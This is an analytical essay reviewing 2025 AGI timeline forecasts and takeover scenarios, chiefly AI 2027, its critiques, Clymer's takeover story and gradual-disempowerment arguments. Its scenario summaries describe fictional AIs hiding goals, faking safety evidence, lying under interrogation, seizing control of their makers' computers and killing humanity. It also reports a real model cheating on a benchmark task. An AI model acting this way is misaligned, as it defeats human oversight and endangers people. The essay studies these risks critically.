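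A trend this regular is unusual in AI, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends starting from it, while admitting that people had accused the group of relying too heavily on straight lines. But the tasks behind the trend are limited, because most had clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer. When METR separated messier tasks from tidier ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on messy tasks of under an hour. A version of GPT-4 had already passed that rate on tidy tasks fifteen months earlier. METR also averages human times over successful attempts only, so if one person in ten thousand could do a task, and did it in an hour, it would count as a one-hour task.

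### Extending the trend to a superhuman coder

Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic forecast when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the best engineer. The AI would not need to be good at choosing which experiments to run.

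Their first variant, "time horizon extension", continues METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for such an AI. Jurkovic set that length at 250 hours, or a month and a half of working time, while Lifland set it at 20,000 hours, or ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the times came from the best people, but he raised the figure to allow for the limits of METR's tasks and timings.

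Jurkovic and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's long-run and recent rates. Jurkovic gave a 50% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 40% chance that it would shrink. Lifland gave 45% to each, and both left 10% for a slowdown. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Here is how the choice matters. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At 4.5 months each they take 45 months, which leads from March 2025 to December 2028. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, for a total of about 29 months. That moves the date to August 2027. Lifland's threshold takes a little over sixteen doublings:

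| Growth of the 80% horizon from March 2025 | Reaches 250 hours | Reaches 20,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Starts at 4.5 months, and each doubling is 10% shorter | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The full model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way, which makes all the dates earlier.

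Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration for two main reasons. Recent doublings had been quicker, though they admitted that this was weak evidence. They also thought that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new abilities. Lifland has since added that an AI better than people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is decent evidence that growth eventually speeds up, but it doesn't show when. Lifland told AXRP that they chose the 10% figure because it seemed roughly reasonable.

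### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second variant, which starts by estimating when AI will score 1.5 on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering. One of the other two tasks was excluded because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. A score of 1.5 is about what the best human could get with eight hours for each task. The median human scored 0.66 in that time, and the best AI result was around 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

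An AI that does well on tidy eight-hour problems still can't replace a company's engineers. The forecasters therefore listed what it would lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close if AI progress continued at its 2024 pace. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also contributed to the model. The median estimates were:

| What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
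| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle large existing codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Do all this cheaply and thirty times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
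| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch was more optimistic about long tasks than the other two and much more pessimistic about working without feedback. Only the task length and cost estimates are based on much data.

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people have a poor record of listing such gaps, because they discover new ones whenever AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, with the concession that people once thought of chess in the same way. The objection seems right to me about the last row of the table, where Lifland allowed less than six months for all the gaps nobody had thought of and FutureSearch allowed more than a year.

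Both variants gave wide ranges. This table has the April 2025 medians for a superhuman coder, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

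The last row includes each forecaster's allowance for factors the model omits. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explained that it added about a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the companies might suffer setbacks or focus on something else.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows nine months later. To justify that pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use an "AI R&D progress multiplier" in *Takeoff Forecast*. The multiplier is 5 if one week of research with AI's help improves a company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it, given the same computing power. For each stage of AI, they estimate how long humans alone would need to reach the next, then divide by a multiplier that rises as the AI improves.

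| Stage | Multiplier | Humans alone would reach the next stage in | Median date in the forecast | Date in the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| AI that matches the best AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
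| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, requires four years of human research at the normal pace. That would take almost ten months at five times the pace, or two months at 25 times. In the simulation, the pace rises from five to 25 times during the step, and there is a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, so the step takes about four months. All three steps together compress 118 years of human research into about thirteen months.

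Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding would go about a hundred times faster, but the multiplier is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from using the computers better, for instance by giving all of them to the most promising project for a while, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before a run begins.

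For the multiplier of 25, they imagined every researcher working thirty times faster with the same number of chips. Each would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimated would cut progress per hour to 22% of normal, so the net gain was about sevenfold. They multiplied that by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then reduced the product to 26 because identical copies share blind spots. The 22% came partly from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, and the 2.5 from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another method gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

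The 19-year figure is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that reaching an AI as good as a typical company researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 level, and that matching the best researcher takes 5 more. This second step increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next stage as twice as large a jump, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, adding 19 years. If the second step took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years.

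AI 2027 was open about its uncertainty. Its 80% range for superintelligence, assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, ran from June 2027 to after 2100, and it estimated that humans might need between 2.4 years and a million years for the last step alone. Lifland had a better argument for a fast takeoff if the coder arrives early. An early arrival would mean that AI had needed less computing power and research than expected, and the later stages would probably need less too. This supports the scenario's fast takeoff once the coder exists, but it doesn't make the March 2027 date more likely.

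### The authors' own dates and Max Harms's objection

AI 2027's writers mostly expected AGI later than their scenario depicts. AI Futures Project gives their medians in April 2025 as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 only that February, chiefly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either variant of his model gave, because he allowed for the model being flawed or incomplete, and he added a year to that for AGI.

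AI 2027 kept its date partly for practical reasons. 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the work began, and he changed his mind when the draft was nearly finished. Lifland has said that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. The other authors agreed to 2027 because it was at or near the year they thought most likely.

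Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a most likely year is not a median. According to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms's own most likely timeline had humans losing control mostly in 2028, and Harms agreed with the scenario that there was a strong chance everyone would be effectively dead within six years. But Harms pointed out that nobody connected with the scenario, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move so fast. In the discussion of the piece, someone from the project agreed and gave a median for AGI in the second half of 2028.

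Building a story one step at a time can make this problem worse. A project might have ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking six. A writer who picks the likelier outcome for every step will have the project finished in 20 months, which happens less than 3% of the time. Typically three steps will run late, so the median and the most likely total are both 32 months.

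Lifland answered that the story's timeline was earlier than the authors' medians but not their modes, which were mostly 2027 or 2028. The simulations partly support this. In April his two variants had modal years of 2026 and 2027, with medians of August 2027 and December 2028. Using a modal year is defensible if readers know about it, but putting it in the title was risky. Some readers worried that if 2027 passed uneventfully, the public would dismiss the whole warning. Others thought people should hear about a danger this large even if it was less than 50% likely to come so soon.

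### titotal's critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model and its code. Much of it concerned the accelerating curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together can never take more than 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around December 2028, whatever length of task a superhuman coder has to manage. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

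Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that they should ideally have included uncertainty about it, but they found titotal's alternatives less plausible. titotal then pointed out that the curve goes from tasks of a thousand work-years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks. The model counts AI's help with research separately, so ordinary human research would have to produce that jump in five weeks. I find this a persuasive objection to the far end of the curve, but a weaker one to Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours, which the horizon reaches while a doubling still takes about a month and a half.

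titotal also ran the model's research speed-ups backwards in time. They implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Kokotajlo and Lifland said at the time that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique and that the size of the speed-up seemed reasonable. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged a bug in the formula. A multiplier of 1.1 means that AI adds 0.1 to the normal pace, and only that 0.1 should have grown. The code made the whole 1.1 grow instead. Halfway to a superhuman coder with a multiplier of 8.5, research was going 3.06 times as fast as normal when it should have been going 1.87 times as fast. Correcting this would have made the median about nine months later.

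Lifland had already fixed a different mistake in an update dated May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The original model assumed that doubling researchers' productivity doubles the rate of progress, but progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Mostly because of this correction, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first variant and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. The two variants still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

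Another problem with the second variant was that its simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment, not the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal added that the curve assumed a maximum score of 2.0, and that without this assumption it showed AI already near its ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasonably replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions score 1.0. They agreed that they should have made the adjustment to the dates clear, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

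They also conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of the model. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, which relied on companies releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that this was, if anything, evidence against acceleration. They paid titotal $500 for finding the errors. At first they said the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say it might. That July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

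The remaining disagreement was about judgment. titotal drew six curves that could defensibly fit METR's data, and they put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to 2035, or never. The model had at least nine adjustable parameters and only about eleven data points, so it could produce almost any date its makers found plausible. titotal offered no replacement and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that people have to make decisions anyway, that every AGI forecast needs estimates without much data behind them, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. Lifland told AXRP that the problem would last until forecasters agreed on which trend to extend and how far it had to go. That December, the group replaced the model with one that, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full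 automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did.

titotal's objections are strong enough that nobody should rely on the model for a particular year. They are weaker as a reason to expect AGI in the distant future. Without the accelerating curve, and with no help from AI in doing the research, METR's seven-month doubling time still reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2034. To get much later dates, the trend has to slow down, or success on METR's tidy tasks has to be a poor guide to an engineer's real work.

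## What the 2025 scenarios said about society after AGI

The mistakes in its dating model do not affect much of *AI 2027*, because the story continues to 2030 and could in principle start in a later year. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, alignment succeeds, and a committee of ten to twenty people controls superintelligence, with no guarantee that they will ever give up that control. In other scenarios from 2025, people lose influence to obedient AI, or to a few companies whose AI falls short of AGI.

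### Jobs and public opinion before the split

Both endings share the same events up to October 2027. In late 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its last one. AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, so junior programmers struggle to find work, while people who can manage and check teams of AIs earn a lot. The stock market rises 30% that year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

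OpenBrain then keeps its better models for its own research, which delays their effect on everyone else's work. In May 2027 the president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent and wonder about an economic crisis, but they still have some time because the best models are unreleased. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheap version that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Firms almost stop hiring new programmers. One in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend, but 60% disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, and points to the stock market.

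In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company. By then AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. It has also created some jobs, so unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Economists disagree about AI's effects. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem.

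In this scenario, people lose control of AI before most of them lose their jobs. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the big job losses come in 2028. A government that waited for bad unemployment figures would therefore act too late. But this order depends on the scenario's nine-month takeoff. If takeoff lasted five years, firms would have time to replace much of their staff before anyone built superintelligence.

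### The race ending

After the leak, OpenBrain's managers and several government officials form an Oversight Committee to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4. The evidence against the model is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then gains power mainly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than any human could, brokers favours between politicians, and fakes the evidence that it is safe. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

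In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. People lose their jobs, but tax revenue soars and politicians are unusually generous to them. Many move to special economic zones, where they are paid very well to build factories under Agent-5's direction, delivered through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 America and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposedly designed to benefit both countries but is actually a bargain between the two misaligned AIs.

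By then nearly everyone is either pretending to do a job or living on a luxurious basic income. AI has cured most diseases and ended poverty. But the factories keep spreading, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are an obstacle. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

For about two years before that, most people are better off by any ordinary measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the economy of 2028 in nearly the same words in both endings, including the claim that AI manages the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". A citizen therefore couldn't tell from prosperity alone which ending they were living in.

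The repeated passage is also one of the weaker parts of the scenario. It doesn't explain how the AI administrators make people happy to lose their work, or why the AI companies' owners go along with it. *AI 2027* is much more detailed about chips and security than about how people without jobs get an income, which it mostly leaves to a superhuman civil service.

### The slowdown ending and control of the AI

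In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then questions older copies separately about their research. The copies contradict one another, which exposes their lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its researchers build a weaker model, Safer-1, that has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its plans. The researchers repeatedly change the training and read the results until they produce Safer-2, which has the intended goals. Safer-2 helps build Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence, by April 2028.

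An aligned AI follows human orders, so somebody has to decide whose orders it follows. OpenBrain's written rules for its models are vague on this but seem to give the company's leaders the highest authority. The president has used emergency powers to sell most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The rivals' bosses join the enlarged Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

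Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. A few of them could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and it would pass that loyalty on to its successors. In the story nobody tries this yet, because they fear that their allies or the AIs might betray them, and because the AI's English reasoning, which exposes misaligned plans, would also expose hidden loyalties. As safeguards, the committee then requires all members to approve any change to the AI's rules and lets every member read the others' conversations with it.

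Successful alignment makes this danger worse in one respect. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or change sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in an appendix that a ruler with loyal AI could replace all of them, even the supporters who helped in the takeover. In the race ending, no human can do this, because the AI isn't loyal to any of them. In the same appendix, they suggest training AI to obey the law and stay out of constitutional crises, giving many groups access to similar AI advisers, and having many people monitor the most powerful uses of AI.

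Ordinary people live comfortably in the slowdown ending, though some details are unpleasant. The public version of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job, and the committee gives both candidates in the 2028 election equal help from AI. By 2029 poverty is disappearing even in developing countries, but inequality has soared. Some people have makeshift government jobs and others live on the basic income. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime, and everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

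In one ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, as it comes from oil in some poor countries. The scenario cites *The Intelligence Curse*, which argues that powerful people lose their incentive to look after a population they no longer need. In 2030 of the same ending, AI helps organise a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections, and countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

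The story ends without settling who rules. According to the appendix on this question, the committee can't hold this much power alongside a working democracy forever, because people would eventually notice and demand it back. Members who prefer shared power might then alert Congress, which could have real influence if the committee were split and the AIs didn't all back one side. Control could spread from the committee to Congress and perhaps to the public. But members who wanted to keep power could purge the others. Some might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their old crimes, and the AI might offer them a nonviolent way to end democracy that was almost certain to work and would even look democratic.

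Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible. They think the struggle would most likely be decided in 2028, and that by 2030 the committee would know the result even if outsiders did not. The November 2028 election might therefore be fair without deciding who holds power.

The columnist Ross Douthat introduced his New York Times interview with Kokotajlo by saying that the forecast pointed to either a "weird, post-scarcity utopia" or machines that threaten to kill us. The hopeful ending is more worrying than Douthat's description suggests, because even reaching it requires what Kokotajlo and colleagues call optimistic assumptions about alignment, along with luck and the right people winning the power struggles. They don't recommend it as a plan, although they think OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it. When the group later published its own proposals, Alexander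 stressed in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they were a wish list and not another prediction.

### Losing influence to obedient AI

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L, also assumes that alignment works. By 2027 researchers know how to train a model so that they can change its goals later. Many companies, governments and AI systems compete, and no committee controls a single superintelligence. A rogue AI would struggle to defeat all its rivals.

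In this scenario, advanced AI arrives nearly as early as in *AI 2027*. Anthropic has superhuman AI for coding, mathematics and AI research in 2028, but progress still depends on expensive experiments, and the AI is not much better than people at choosing which ones to run. Most good organisations stop hiring technical staff around 2028. In the early 2030s humans still make the strategic decisions, but they delegate more of them each year. Astral Codex Ten noted the scenario's "extremely slow takeoff" and that it avoids both mass unemployment and a basic income because governments require employers to keep people in jobs.

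These jobs give people an income, but nobody needs the work they do. After a power struggle, China's Communist Party promises that at least a billion Han Chinese people will always exist and be free to have children. A government would need to promise this only if it could do without its citizens. One reader supported such promises and wanted them made now, perhaps in the American constitution, while people still have the power to ask for them.

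The ending explains how people could lose control even if every AI obeys its user. A thousand people give orders to a thousand AIs. Some orders bring the people who gave them more money and power, which they use to give more orders of the same kind. Others use up resources and stop. After many rounds, the world consists mostly of whatever spreads fastest, which might be something none of the thousand people wanted.

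Readers disputed this. One asked why people would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. Another argued that keeping one's values would take very little of an AI economy's resources, and that machines can copy themselves so accurately that competition would hardly change them. If that is right, a group could keep its values for as long as it liked. L Rudolf L answered that greater intelligence should make competition tighter and leave fewer resources to spare for this, but could see a case for either endless competition or values that nobody can ever change.

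The readers also asked who would protect people after the economy stopped needing them. One expected AI companies with robot armies to displace the American government. L Rudolf L thought politicians were too good at recognising threats to their power for that to happen, and put more trust in how political elites see themselves. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. The precedent for relying on this was Britain in the 1700s, where early opposition to slavery owed more to Britons' view of themselves as a uniquely free people than to concern for the slaves. Leaders' views of themselves might protect people, but billions would then depend on how a few see themselves, and Britain remained a major slave-trading power for most of that century.

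### A second takeover story and a set of ten endings

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, a story by Redwood Research researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), describes AI taking over within about two years, starting in early 2025. A company trains a model called U3 through repeated self-improvement. U3 automates the company's research and secretly develops its own goals while appearing cooperative. Some people worry that they can't understand its reasoning, but competition between companies and countries makes it easy to ignore them. Once superintelligent, U3 gains covert control of its makers' computers. It then sets off a war, releases engineered biological weapons that kill most of humanity, and keeps a small group of survivors under its control.

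In the race ending of *AI 2027*, as in Clymer's story, AI does the research, nobody can read its reasoning, it hides its goals, and the race continues despite warnings. The similarity is weak evidence that events would go this way, since both stories start from much the same assumptions. Comparing Clymer with L Rudolf L is more informative. Both expect AI to transform research before 2030, but their endings are very different because they disagree about whether alignment will be hard and whether superintelligence will follow quickly.

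The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) is meant to cover a range of futures instead of one. The think tank, which writes mainly for European policymakers, builds five core scenarios, with two endings each, from two questions: whether AI automates its own research and improves fast or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

In "Plateau", AI never becomes generally intelligent. Developers run out of good training data, and models learn to trick the software that grades them. In one ending, investors lose interest, and cheap, modest AI spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a capable model that anyone can download, and hackers use the uncensored versions. Ransomware hits shops and local governments, people stop trusting digital news, and small firms have to buy protection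 from AI companies that helped cause the problem.

In "Big AI", agents transform whole industries but still need human oversight. After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves towards restricting freely available models, which helps a few large firms take over the market. In one ending, the firms' digital workers drive growth while human workers are left behind. In the other, the firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them, although the scenario involves neither AGI nor misaligned AI.

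| Scenario | AGI arrives | Who holds power at the end | What happens to ordinary people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*, race | July 2027 | Consensus-1, a misaligned AI | Two comfortable years, then death in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | July 2027 | The Oversight Committee, unless it has given power up | Basic income or makeshift jobs, with huge inequality |
| *A History of the Future* | Gradually, from the late 2020s | States and competing organisations that rely on AI | Protected jobs and little influence |
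| Clymer | By about 2027 | U3, a misaligned AI | Most die, and a small remnant lives under U3's control |
| "Plateau", first ending | Never | Nobody in particular | Gradual change and useful tools |
| "Plateau", second ending | Never | Governments and AI security firms | Constant cybercrime and distrust |
| "Big AI", second ending | Not needed | A handful of companies | Convenience and dependence |

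The Centre for Future Generations began this work in August 2024, after Aschenbrenner's essay but before the company leaders' statements of early 2025. Its staff exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team and drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, so the two projects were not independent.

The team started with 25 factors that could affect the future of AI and kept nine, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether anyone can align systems too advanced for people to judge. Each factor was either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded the ones that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Job loss was among the 25 but not the nine, because they thought it depended mainly on how autonomous AI became. That is reasonable for unemployment itself, but it leaves out some political choices, since two countries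 with identical AI could have very different rules about who can be dismissed and who gets an income.

### How much scenarios can show

Someone writing a scenario has to fill in steps that a general argument can skip. A person arguing only that AI must be aligned doesn't have to describe what happens afterward. To write the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide whom the aligned AI obeyed, how an election would work, and whether the committee would give up its power.

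Readers can also check a scenario's details. In L Rudolf L's scenario, robot factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. One reader calculated that one square mile of factories would cover most of the planet after 25 doublings, so they would have to double about once a year. The reader thought this was achievable with technology slightly better than today's, since a modern Tesla factory can produce its own weight in cars in about a year, but expected superhuman AI to be much faster. Other readers asked for the reasoning behind the scenario's unexplained claim that people can now correct an AI's goals. Both *AI 2027* and *A History of the Future* depend on a successful alignment method that nobody has yet demonstrated on a superhuman system.

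The same details can make a story feel more probable than it is. Each one makes the scenario easier to imagine, but also adds a way for it to be wrong. Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy: people judge a detailed story likelier than a vaguer claim that includes it. Suppose someone gives the race ending these invented probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

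| Step | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| AI automates AI research by the end of 2027 | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 50% |
| It is misaligned and avoids being shut down | 40% |
| American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal | 30% |
| The resulting AI kills people instead of keeping them alive | 50% |

None of the steps seems absurd, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.9%. Including the exact months, the committee's vote and the chemical spray would lower the figure further.

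A low probability for the whole story is little evidence that the general danger is small. The same person might give an 80% chance that AI automates research at some point, a 90% chance that superintelligence eventually follows, and again a 40% chance that it is misaligned and nobody stops it. Multiplying these gives 29%. The broader claim that misaligned AI ends up in control doesn't depend on the date, the deal or the killing. Multiplying probabilities is also easy to abuse, because a critic can split any forecast into more steps. Twenty steps with a 90% chance each come to 12%, and people who estimate many steps separately often forget that each step makes the next more likely if it happens.

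Having several endings is useful as long as readers don't treat them as equally likely. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It left them out because misuse mattered more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely", so the share of its endings that go badly isn't an estimate of risk.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork, and say that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Predicting what superhuman AI will do, they write, is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They think that saying only that such an AI would find some way to win would have lost much of the project's value, because having to be concrete taught them more about the strategic situation than the usual discussions did. They explored many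 other branches, say they are "not particularly attached" to this one, and invite critics to write their own from the point where they think the story goes wrong. These are good reasons to write scenarios, but they don't make the published one any more likely.

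## Structural threat models of early 2025 and their dependence on near AGI

Four works from the first four months of 2025 examined power after AGI through general arguments instead of scenarios. In three of them, people lose influence because companies, governments or rulers no longer need them. In the fourth, technology changes too fast for institutions to keep up. None of these mechanisms depends on AGI arriving soon, although most of the writers thought it might.

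### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state run without them.

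In the economy, people earn wages and spend them on things they want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for work has accounted for about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, most money stops flowing to workers, and firms cater to whoever has it instead. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to rivals that don't. People and employers also stop paying for training in jobs they expect AI to take, which makes people less useful before the AI arrives. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so workers could easily take the early rise as proof that the pessimists were wrong.

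For a while, people might live well on dividends or benefits as AI businesses directed more and more of the economy. Later, those businesses could outbid people for land and energy, and people could struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looked rich.

Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on material themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and their writing became training data for later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

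Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which helps to explain why they built schools and extended the vote. A government that taxed AI companies, used AI police and relied on AI to draft its laws could still hold elections, but it would have much less reason to care what voters thought.

Using one of these systems to repair another may not work. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone who has lost a job. Those people have an income again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes, so the problem has moved from the economy into politics. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax and winning over the public. This is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stop the process even if they noticed it.

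Some readers objected that the argument overlooks the owners of AI systems. If the systems do what their owners want, the profits go to human shareholders, who can spend them as they please. The result might be terrible inequality, but some people would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They expect AI's work to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and they cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent suggests that today's owners could lose their power, but since the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, it gives little reason to think that no humans would gain it.

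Kulveit and colleagues give no date for AGI. They write that people could lose their influence through many smaller changes, "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". They quote a forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch, but their argument doesn't rely on its dates. In 2024, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, and he placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

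It does require AI to keep improving until it can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI levelled off well short of AGI, companies and governments would still need people, and the process would stall.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (who wrote *A History of the Future* as L Rudolf L), makes a narrower argument about money. They expect firms to replace their staff starting with the most junior. In their example, an AI released in 2030 does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms first hire fewer graduates, then none, and wait for a recession before they announce layoffs. Each new model can do more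 senior work than the last, and firms that hold back lose to competitors.

Governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If most revenue comes from AI companies, spending on citizens no longer pays for itself. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government has little financial reason to fund the schools. It may also hesitate to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, in case it falls behind countries that don't tax them.

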